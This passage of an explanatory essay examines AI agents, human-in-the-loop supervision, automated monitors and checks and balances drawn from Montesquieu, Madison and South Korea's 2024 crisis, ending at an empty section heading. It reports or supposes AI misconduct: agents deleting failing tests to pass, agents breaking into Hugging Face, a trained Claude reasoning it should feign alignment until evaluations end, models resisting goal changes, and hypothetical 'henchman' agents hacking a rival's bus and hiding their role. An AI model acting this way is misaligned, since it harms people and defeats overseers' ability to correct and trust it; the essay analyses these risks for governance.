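# Checks and balances for AI agents, and what happens when human supervision is removed

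## AI agents and the ways people supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment system. A chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one, while an agent built on the same model can open files, run programs, buy things, check the results and continue, sometimes for hours. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also defines agents as operating "with only limited or intermittent human oversight". Companies and individuals already use agents to produce software, conduct business and handle personal errands. An agentic workflow is a work process in which agents carry out the steps that people used to.

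Gardhouse and her co-authors open with the example of a vending machine that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had Claude run in its office in 2025. Claude was told to stock the machine, set prices and make a profit. It found specialty drinks that employees wanted and adjusted the stock to their preferences. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them, and it lost money that month. A later version did much better in the company's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were small, but the agent placed orders itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it.

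People who hold power over others are usually subject to limits. A minister needs officials who will carry out an order, a court can strike the order down, and a minister who breaks the law can go to prison. Each of these is a check, meaning a power one party holds to block, correct or punish another's use of power. AI agents are now taking over work that carries some power, such as spending money or running computers that other people depend on. It is unclear how many of the old limits still work for agents, because checks depend on conditions that developed around human beings, such as the fear of sanctions and the need for other people's cooperation. A more immediate question is what happens when companies remove the usual check on an agent at work, a person who approves what it does, as they are now doing.

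### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, cites "The export button isn't working, please fix it" as an example of the kind of work a new employee gets. An engineer can now give the same request to an agent.

The agent has two parts. A language model produces text, and a surrounding program, which engineers call a scaffold, gives the model its tools and runs the loop between them. When the model writes out a command, the scaffold executes it and feeds the output back to the model as new text. The model itself cannot touch a file. Every effect on the world passes through the scaffold, so the scaffold is where a person, or another program, can hold an action back. The work on the export button might go like this:

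1. The engineer states the goal. She can set limits at this point, for instance that the agent must leave the billing code alone.
2. The agent reads the fault report and a few files and writes a plan: reproduce the fault, find the code behind the button, correct it, run the tests. She can change the plan before the agent has altered anything.
3. The model makes a tool call, here a command to search the code for every mention of the export function. The scaffold can pause and show her a permission prompt, the message with which an agent asks its user to allow one action. She allows it or refuses.
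4. The result comes back. A colleague renamed the function last week, and the button still uses the old name. If she is watching, she can see whether the agent is on the right track and stop it if not.
5. The agent takes the next step. It corrects the name, runs the tests, gets two failures and edits again. Tool calls and results alternate in this way until the tests pass, and she could refuse any of the calls.
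6. The agent proposes its final change to the shared codebase. A person can read the change and merge it, which makes it part of the product, or send it back. Once customers are using the new version, people can only reverse it.

Most of an agent's work consists of the repeated calls it makes between a user's instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and occasionally more than a hundred. A typical session had about four instructions, or roughly forty actions. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. The agent took about five actions per instruction for novices and about twelve for experts, so the people best able to judge its actions also let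 it take the most between instructions. The data are Anthropic's own, and a model read the transcripts and assigned the ratings. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

### In the loop, on the loop, unsupervised

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. The engineer gets a permission prompt for the search, each edit and each test run. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without approval while a person watches and can stop it. The engineer reads the commands as they run and interrupts when one looks wrong. When an agent is unsupervised, no person approves or watches its actions as they happen, and people see the results later, if at all. Such an agent might take the fault report from a queue overnight, correct the name, release the new version and leave a summary that somebody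 may read in the morning.

What a supervisor can catch also depends on whether they review actions, plans or results. Someone who approves an action sees the exact command, but often not its purpose. Someone who approves a plan knows the purpose but has to trust the agent with the commands, and an agent could carry out a plan that ends in "make the tests pass" by deleting the two tests that fail. Someone who reviews the result sees the finished code change and may well notice a deleted test. But if the agent sent a copy of the customer database to an outside server while working on the fix, the code change would not show it.

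Real workflows mix these kinds of supervision. An engineer may approve the plan, leave the agent unsupervised for its forty actions, and then require their own approval for the merge. A human is then in the loop only for the merge, even if the company describes the whole process that way.

It is becoming less common for people to approve each action an agent takes. According to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Anthropic scheduled "auto mode" to become the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team subscribers on 14 August 2026. In that mode a classifier, a program that sorts proposed actions into those it allows and those it doesn't, approves most tool calls in the user's place. The user is on the loop only while she watches, and otherwise the agent is unsupervised. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of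 uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which the company takes as a sign that better models are only part of the reason. Experienced users also approve actions automatically more often.

Anthropic rates its own research on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy, with no human in the loop). According to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of its AI research and development had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached AL5. At AL4, a person gives a broad instruction and the AI does most of the work "while a human supervises". That wording covers both an engineer who watches every command and one who reads the outcome the next day.

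### What growing power means

An agent can become more powerful without wanting power. In supervision, an agent's power means how much change it can cause before a person steps in. This depends on how long a task it can complete, which systems it can reach, how many copies run at once and how fast they work.

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time *t*. The curve is 1 / (1 + exp(*b* log *t* − *a*)), with *a* and *b* fitted for each model. The model's 50% time horizon is the *t* at which the curve equals one half, which happens when *b* log *t* equals *a*. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,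 lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. Anthropic puts the horizon's recent doubling time at roughly four months.

METR gives several warnings about these numbers in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for 12 hours. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack, and the human times are for people new to the project. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using, and even values well below that are very uncertain. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A 50% horizon also does not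 mean that an agent has an even chance on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor may not know beforehand which kind of task they are handing over.

METR's curve also assumes that difficulty for the AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means a steady doubling time need not reflect steady progress.

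*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

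Agents succeed less often on real work than the horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI measured all this itself. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart, and the forecasts that extend it, badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He has a point about agents' current ability, since METR itself describes its tasks as tidy. But OpenAI's data still show agents improving, with the success rates for both task lengths at least doubling in seven months.

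METR, an outside organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with human researchers still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR says the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning on how much of the speed-up comes from AI, so readers have to take that part largely on trust.

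Agents' access to real systems is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure, also self-reported, counts merged lines that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, partly because the remaining lines include code that no human wrote by hand. In one case, an engineer gave Claude access to a live computing cluster after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Agents have also entered systems they were not given access to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

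METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The people who read the output have not sped up to match. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human code review has become a bottleneck there, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged.

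Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. It analysed more than a billion decisions they made that month, or about 370 a second. No staff could approve actions at that rate, so a monitoring program checks every action before it is executed. The program blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 cases a week to people. These figures are also self-reported, though Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

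## What checks and balances are and why they work on people

Anthropic's monitoring program can block an agent's action before it happens, much as a president can veto a bill. Political writers have studied vetoes and similar powers since the eighteenth century, always with human power-holders in mind. They argued that a veto restrains a king or a parliament because of what people want and fear.

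### Dividing power and blocking it

In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution* (1748), part of *The Spirit of the Laws*, the French philosopher Montesquieu observed that anyone who holds power tends to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. To prevent this, he argued that "power should be a check to power". He divided the powers of a state into making laws, carrying them out and judging individual cases. He warned that a ruler who both makes and carries out the laws can make tyrannical laws and enforce them tyrannically, and that a judge who also makes the laws has arbitrary control over people's lives.

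Separation of powers means giving these tasks to different bodies, while a check is one body's power to block another. People have confused the two at least since the debate over the US Constitution in 1787 and 1788, when critics complained that the draft mixed the departments of government, for example by letting the president veto laws. James Madison, who defended the draft in the newspapers, replied in *The Federalist 47* (1788). He agreed that all powers in the same hands would be "the very definition of tyranny", but argued that Montesquieu could only have meant that nobody who holds the whole of one power should also hold the whole of another. Montesquieu had taken the British constitution as his model, and there the king could reject any law and appointed the judges. Madison also reviewed the constitutions of the American states and found none that kept the departments fully apart.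 Maryland's stated that they ought to be forever separate, but the legislature there appointed the head of the executive.

In *The Federalist 48* (1788) Madison went further and argued that some mixing of powers is necessary. He called written limits "parchment barriers" and thought that a strong branch would cross them unless the others had some control over it. *Checks, Not Balances* (2022), by the law professors Macey and Richardson, builds a theory on this argument. It holds that one branch breaches the separation of powers only if it deprives another of its ability to act as a check. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, wanted a simple division with exclusive powers for each branch, so that voters would know whom to blame. Many of them saw the presidential veto as a breach of the separation of powers because it gave the executive a share in lawmaking. Macey and Richardson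 see the veto as one of the devices that preserve the separation. They developed the theory to defend federal agencies against constitutional challenges, and they do not claim that it is the only plausible reading of the founders.

The distinction between dividing work and creating a check is useful for agents, whoever is right about the founders. A company could have one agent write code, another test it and another release it. If the testing agent cannot stop a release, the company has divided the work without creating a check. An engineer who does none of the work still holds a check if the coding agent cannot merge its change without her approval.

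### Why a check restrains a person

Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that the people who run each department of government need both the legal means to resist the others and "personal motives" for doing so. A judge who can strike down a law might not use that power if the legislature sets her salary. Madison's and Montesquieu's arguments rest on five requirements for a check, though neither writer listed them: sanctions, many hands, separate interests, comprehension and authority to stop.

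South Korea's martial law crisis of 2024 shows these conditions at work. At 10:28 pm on 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. According to I·CONnect, the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*, about 1,900 police officers blocked the National Assembly, some lawmakers climbed the walls, and more than 200 soldiers entered around midnight. Citizens and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances, according to Regan, Seo and Bae's *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (2026). The lawmakers voted unanimously against martial law, and Yoon backed down within six hours.

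Sanctions restrain people who have something to lose, such as office, money or liberty. Montesquieu held that no one should be able to put the king on trial, but that his ministers must face punishment for what they do in his name. He contrasted this with the ancient city of Gnidus, where the law let no one call magistrates to account, even after they left office, so the people never got redress. In South Korea, the Constitutional Court voted eight to none in April 2025 to remove President Yoon, who lost his immunity at once, according to I·CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. The Supreme Court has since upheld a seven-year prison sentence, and he is appealing a life sentence for rebellion, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The threat of removal had not deterred him from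 declaring martial law, even though another president, Park Geun-hye, had lost her office by impeachment in 2017, as Gong notes in *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law* (2025).

Most abuses of power also require many people to cooperate. Montesquieu wanted to be able to punish ministers because a king cannot abuse his power without bad counsellors, and a counsellor who may go to prison has a reason to refuse. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made the point more generally in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, saying that someone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs a great many willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be. *Liberty by Design* counts employees who might refuse illegal acts among the "implicit guardrails" that automation will remove. South Korean law required Yoon to let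 the cabinet deliberate before declaring martial law, which gave his ministers a chance to object. He got round this requirement. Several of the 11 members he called to his office testified that he had simply informed them of his decision, and he called nine others too late or not at all. The defence minister, the commanders and the police went along with him. A court later sentenced the defence minister to 30 years in prison and four other former officials to between three and 18 years.

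Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". A checker should lose something if the power-holder gets away with an abuse, so the two need separate interests. Montesquieu's counterexample is Venice, which had different bodies for making laws, executing them and judging, but drew all their magistrates from the same nobility, so the three amounted to almost a single power. Separate interests also protect against common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Madison wanted two legislative chambers elected in different ways, and he valued the division between state and federal governments because each could resist the other. In South Korea the opposition controlled the Assembly. According to the judge who gave him a life sentence, Yoon also tried to arrest the leader of his own party, which probably made it easier for that party's members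 to vote against him.

A checker has to understand what the power-holder is doing soon enough to respond. Madison considered legislatures more dangerous than executives partly because a legislature's powers are broad and hard to define, so it can hide encroachments in complicated measures. A power grab by a governor or a court would be obvious. Pennsylvania required its legislature to print public bills in advance so that people could consider them. A council of censors, which met in 1783 and 1784 to examine whether the government had kept to the constitution, found that the legislature had broken this rule for many laws without any apparent need.

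Checks also depend on how quickly the executive can act. Montesquieu thought the legislature should be able to examine afterwards how the executive had carried out its laws, but not to halt it in the middle of an action, because execution "has its natural limits". This assumes that an executive can do only a limited amount between reviews. Yoon's soldiers reached the parliament building about an hour and a half after his broadcast, and lawmakers used that time to get there themselves. At the rate Anthropic reported for August 2026, its internal agents make about two million decisions in the same amount of time.

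Finally, the power-holder has to obey the checker's decision. Montesquieu distinguished the power of resolving, which is the right to make or amend a decision, from the power of rejecting, which is only the right to annul someone else's. When a person with the power of rejecting approves a decision, he wrote, the approval means only that he does not intend to reject it. A permission prompt gives an agent's user this power of rejecting. The power to stop a decision can be limited and still be useful. New York's Council of Revision had ten days to reject a bill, and the legislature could override it by a two-thirds vote of each house. Yoon complied when the South Korean Assembly called for an end to martial law (USALI, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). His lawyers argued that the matter was purely political and did not belong in court, but the Constitutional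 Court held that it could review even a "highly political decision" of this sort (*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, translation published by The Korea Herald).

### How human checks fail

According to Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints or geniuses. That may be so, but checks on people often fail, so an agent's overseers should not have to meet an ideal that no government has reached.

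Thomas Jefferson, whom Madison quotes at length, complained of capture in Virginia. The state's constitution separated the three branches of government, but the judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their living, and some of them for staying in office. Jefferson thought they were unlikely to resist if the legislature took over their powers. Collusion is harder to spot because nobody objects. The Pennsylvania executive also broke the constitution. The war explained some of the breaches, and in most of the others the executive had done what the legislature was known to want.

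Party loyalty can undo Madison's scheme without anybody breaking a rule. He expected legislators to defend their branch's powers against the president, but a member of the president's party may care more about the party. Macey and Richardson cite legal scholars who argue that competition between parties quickly overwhelmed competition between branches. Their own theory avoids the problem because it concerns only each branch's capacity to check the others, "whether or not it is exercised in a given case". Knowing that a branch has this capacity may be enough to decide whether a law is constitutional, but not to predict whether a power-holder will actually meet resistance. Madison himself feared that an executive with an absolute veto would lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

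Emergencies give power-holders a reason to suspend checks. Montesquieu thought a legislature that feared a conspiracy could let the executive imprison suspects without the usual safeguards, but only "for a short and limited time". Many of the Pennsylvania executive's breaches resulted from the war. Yoon claimed that the opposition harboured "anti-state forces", and he used an emergency power against the body that could end the emergency.

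The conditions can also conflict with each other. Pennsylvania's executive was a large council, and Madison thought its members were bolder about taking unauthorised measures because no individual answered for what the council did. In this case, having many hands weakened the sanctions. The Anti-Federalists made a similar objection to the whole Constitution. They argued that voters cannot tell which body to blame when several share each decision, so keeping interests separate reduces comprehension. Companies that add more reviewers to an agentic workflow may run into both problems.

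### The transfer argument

These considerations suggest an argument about AI agents:

1. Checks restrain people because, and to the extent that, the five conditions hold.
2. AI agents lack some of these conditions. An agent has no salary to lose, for example, and may not need other people's cooperation.
3. If a condition is missing and nothing replaces it, a check that depends on it restrains less.
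4. So institutions copied from human government will restrain agents less than they restrain people, unless something replaces what is missing.

Hadshar has a similar worry. She told Qureshi that the present system of checks developed over centuries for human speeds and abilities, and that it is unclear whether it will carry over to AI. This is a good reason for doubt, but not yet evidence that any particular check will fail.

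The evidence for premise 1 is mostly historical. In Virginia and Venice the formal division of powers survived while the restraint disappeared, and in both cases a missing condition explains why. A check that held without one of the conditions would count against the premise. But Macey and Richardson warn that anyone who samples past practice can find support for their favourite political theory, and examples supporting the five conditions could be selected in the same way. Madison and Montesquieu also picked their examples to win an argument. A systematic comparison of many constitutions would be more convincing.

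Experiments can test premise 2, one condition at a time. Researchers can measure whether an agent behaves differently when it faces a penalty, whether it refuses an unlawful order, whether models from different companies make the same mistakes, and whether a reviewer finds faults planted in an agent's work. The results may differ from one condition to another. Authority to stop might even be stronger over agents than over people. Yoon used his security forces to resist arrest, whereas the people who run an agent's scaffold can switch the agent off. This advantage lasts only while the agent stays within systems its overseers control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face went outside them.

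The best evidence for premise 3 would come from giving the same agent the same tasks under different checks and counting the harmful actions that get through. Replacement checks need the same test. A program that screens every action might make up for an agent's lack of fear, but someone would have to show that it stops the kinds of acts that fear of punishment stops in people.

Agents can do harm without ambition, although checks and balances were designed for people who seek power. Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* describes his view of human nature as rather gloomy, with selfishness, pride and envy among the tendencies that a constitution has to moderate. Madison wrote that no government would be necessary "if men were angels". If agents have no ambition, it may not matter much that nobody can frighten them, and the argument so far is only that they will be less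 restrained, not that they will do more harm. But Montesquieu thought that even virtue needs limits. Claude did not need ambition to lose money on the vending machine, and an agent without ambitions of its own can still serve those of the person who directs it.

### Rebuilding checks in a new form

Another response is to ask what checks are for. In *rosehadshar's shortform*, a set of exploratory notes, Hadshar considers three possible purposes: to stop any single actor from getting too much power, to prevent unchecked power, and to preserve "something like kindness, integrity, alignment in the overall system". She prefers the last. On this view, a society must keep the system as a whole decent, but it can use new means to do so instead of reproducing the old conditions for each new power-holder.

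Hadshar distinguishes relations between equals, such as two people or two states, from relations between levels, such as a government and its citizens or a superintelligent AI and a human being. Equals need rules and a way to enforce them. Different levels need good information about each other and something that keeps their aims aligned, for instance that each depends on the other. Her notes compare how societies do this today with how they might do it later:

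| Task | Today | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules between equals | Law and social norms | Updated law, and rules that developers train AI systems to follow and can verify that they follow |
| Enforcement between equals | Social pressure, police and, between states, partly the military | Rules that enforce themselves, or a superintelligent AI that acts as a watchman |
| Information between levels | Voting, polls, conversations between managers and staff | AI delegates, and systems that reveal data only for agreed purposes |
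| Alignment between levels | Constitutions, elections, taxation, education | Capital or computing power for citizens, and self-enforcing rules that restrict those above them |

The most important item here is the self-enforcing rule, a limit that holds without a rival to defend it. Madison argued that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", do nothing unless somebody has the means and the motive to defend them. If developers could train an AI system to keep within a limit and verify that it does, the limit would not need that defense, and the lack of sanctions or separate interests would matter much less. This is compatible with the transfer argument, which already allows for replacements, but it would mean focusing more on inventing institutions than on copying them.

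If the verification is faulty, every copy of the system may break the rule in the same way, with no independent checker left to notice. Hadshar also sees a danger in perfect enforcement. Today people can sometimes break a bad law, and police overlook some offences, which limits the damage a badly written rule can do. Perfect enforcement would remove that slack, so the rules and the process for making and amending them would have to be better. She is unsure whether it would be good or bad on balance. New safeguards can also weaken old ones, as she told Qureshi. Audits that look for hidden loyalties in AI models would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but they would also remove one way a company could resist a government trying to seize power.

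## Whether AI agents can be deterred, and whether they would refuse unlawful orders

### What could punish an agent

An AI agent has no office, money or liberty to lose. When it breaks a rule, the people who run it can shut it down, retrain the model behind it, or take away some of its access, for instance to a payment system.

All of these can correct an agent without deterring it. Correction changes what the agent does next time or leaves it unable to repeat the act, whereas deterrence prevents the act because the agent expects a penalty. Suppose the agent that repairs the export button deletes two failing tests so that the rest will pass. The engineer can remove its permission to delete files, and the developer can train the next model against the habit. Neither measure depends on what the agent expected. The threat of such measures would have prevented the deletion only if the agent had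 a goal that shutdown or retraining would set back, expected the engineer to notice, and left the tests alone for that reason. Prison both deters people and keeps them from offending again, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

Shutdown is probably a weak threat to most current agents, since their run ends with the task anyway and other copies of the model keep running. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article about conflict between people and advanced AI, leaves open how to count AI systems as individuals. It suggests that copies with identical goals are best described as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. On that view, ending one copy harms the decision-maker very little.

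Retraining is a more serious threat to a system with a lasting goal, because the retrained model may no longer pursue it. Salib and Goldstein cite evaluations in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. But a system can also avoid retraining by hiding what it is doing. In one experiment they describe, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to be misaligned, and it reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. Because the misalignment was deliberate, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models behave this way. It does illustrate how the threat of retraining could make misalignment harder to find and correct, by giving a system a reason to hide it.

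A stated penalty might change an agent's behaviour even if the agent has nothing to lose. Models respond to the text they receive, and a warning about shutdown may work as an emphatic instruction. In that case, an empty threat would work as well as a real one. The warning also would not protect against the person who writes the agent's instructions, because that person can leave it out.

Salib and Goldstein have another reason to doubt that sanctions would deter future systems that plan over long periods and pursue goals their owners did not intend. The owner of such a system already wants to turn it off or reprogram it. If the system expects this whatever it does, a penalty for breaking the law gives it no further reason to obey.

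### The AI henchmen argument

Punishment also restrains people in power indirectly, by giving their subordinates a reason to refuse unlawful orders. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry that governments will lose this restraint if they staff themselves with "AI henchmen". These agents are trained to be loyal to their principal, the person they act for, but have no built-in constraint against breaking the law on that person's behalf.

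The main example comes from Trump v. United States, the 2024 case in which the US Supreme Court held that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional authority. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised the possibility of a president ordering the Navy's Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Legal scholars dispute whether the ruling would protect that president. Either way, the soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse, and the law professor Jack Goldsmith called the threat of criminal sanctions for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials".

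*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), the longer article behind the essay, describes the same order in a hypothetical 2032, when the team consists of AI agents that specialise in cyber operations. The president, who is losing an election campaign, passes the order through an AI adviser, and no other human handles it. The agents look up her opponent's travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. They imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide their involvement.

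The argument has four steps:

1. Subordinates restrain the people in charge of a government, because they can refuse unlawful orders and have reasons to, including the fear of punishment.
2. AI henchmen have no such fear, and nothing else makes them refuse when breaking the law would serve their principal.
3. Governments will replace subordinates with agents of this kind.
4. So the person in charge loses a restraint, even if every law and institution stays the same.

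The first premise rests on more than fear. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda on AI in the US government, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out that the law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, that a later president's administration may prosecute those who comply, and that officials have moral and political commitments of their own. These restraints can still fail, as they did when President Yoon's defence minister and commanders went along with him despite the risk of prison. But an unlawful project that needs hundreds of people can be stopped by a few refusals or a single leak, so the restraint doesn't require every subordinate to be brave.

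As for the second premise, even a henchman would obey the law much of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. A henchman would avoid crimes that might land its principal in court, so the threat of punishing the principal would indirectly deter the agent. This threat is little help when the principal is immune or the crime is hard to trace. A henchman would also never testify against its principal in exchange for a lighter sentence, and its memory might be erasable.

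Whether real agents are henchmen depends on how developers train them. Anthropic and OpenAI both instruct their models not to take part in illegal activity. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, refused between 85% and 99% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, and complied with between 71% and 85% of those it was supposed to accept. These figures are old and concern forbidden requests in general, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would respond to an unlawful order from a legitimate superior, perhaps split into harmless-looking parts. O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how well deployed models follow the law. They expect some demand for henchmen, since every legal constraint makes an agent less useful to a principal who would like to cut corners.

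O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet transformed how the executive branch works. But a government could lose part of the restraint that human staff provide long before it automates most jobs, because officials could give agents the few tasks that people are most likely to refuse or expose. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan mention agents at the tax authority that choose whom to audit. These agents could discriminate against the president's opponents without any record of a decision to do so, leaving anyone who challenged the audits in court with little evidence.

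The argument is a convincing warning about what happens if nobody constrains government agents. It doesn't establish that agents will inevitably obey, because fear is only one reason people refuse orders, and developers may be able to train an agent to refuse without fear.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI agents, which would serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them, even when ordered to. Existing law imposes duties on people and organisations, so an AI agent cannot currently violate it. The proposal would make agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have any rights. A knife is not to blame for a stabbing, they argue, but if it could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. In an outside critique, *The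 Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for analogues of this status in existing law, including Spain's.

The agent would have to obey only some laws, mainly constitutional law, criminal law and the basic law of torts, which covers wrongful harm to others. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting it run some legal risk rather than refuse every action that might conceivably be illegal, and they leave the amount of risk for further research. Many crimes require a mental state such as intent. A court could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, its written reasoning or, eventually, the model's internal workings, although the written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

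O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress, which controls government spending, could fund AI agents only if they follow the law. It could also specify how the government must demonstrate this before deploying them. The requirement would apply to agents used for the most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. The essay takes no firm position on agents used by private companies, where lawsuits and prosecutions already offer some protection. In government, immunity often blocks both. A test would have to establish that an agent behaves the same way when nobody is watching and that no secret phrase turns off its constraints, but developers do not yet know how to guarantee either.

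Critics can object that law is too vague and contested for an agent to follow. Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can read statutes and court decisions directly. On LegalBench, a 2023 test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82% of the time, though language models recalled the rules correctly only 59% of the time. Newer models can look rules up, and an agent could consult a lawyer in hard cases.

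Better legal reasoning will not settle whether an agent should follow an order that comes with a supporting legal opinion. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, writes such opinions for the executive branch. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a fuller version of the 2026 agenda, lists the growing use of these opinions to protect legally dubious actions among recent strains on American checks and balances. If an agent accepted every opinion, it would refuse almost nothing the president's lawyers had approved, but if it overruled them, it would put its own reading of the law above the president's. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that requiring agents to follow the law might intrude on the president's authority to interpret it for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments that it wouldn't, but they don't yet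 consider the case conclusive.

An agent that refuses orders also holds some power, though only what Montesquieu called a power of rejecting. Soldiers with a duty to disobey unlawful commands have the same power, but they decide separately. Thousands of copies of one model would tend to refuse the same order for the same reason, even when that reason is wrong, and a lawful policy could then stall across a whole department. One remedy would be to let a human official carry out a refused order in their own name and at their own legal risk. The agents could then not block a lawful order permanently, and an unlawful one would again need a person willing to answer for it. The remedy fails if a single loyal official can carry out the order alone.

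Another objection is that whoever trains an agent decides what it refuses. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan answer that law is a more legitimate standard than a company's own values, because elected legislatures make it and courts interpret it. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online version of the proposal, doubted that law was needed, arguing that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This is less reassuring for an AI agent working for the government, which might follow the president's preferences.

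Even if the rules are legitimate, somebody has to train them into the model faithfully. The fuller version of the Institute for Law & AI's agenda reports that the government has tried to pressure AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse. If such pressure succeeded, the government would change the conduct of every copy of the model at once, whereas a president has to find compliant officials one by one. Congress could insist on independent tests, but according to the same agenda, it often acquiesces when presidents encroach on its responsibilities. The proposal would therefore shift a restraint from many subordinates to a few trainers and testers, whom a president would have good reason to try to control.

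Much of this is unsettled even among people who work on law-following AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars and does not try to report a consensus.

### Bureaucratic friction as a check and a cost

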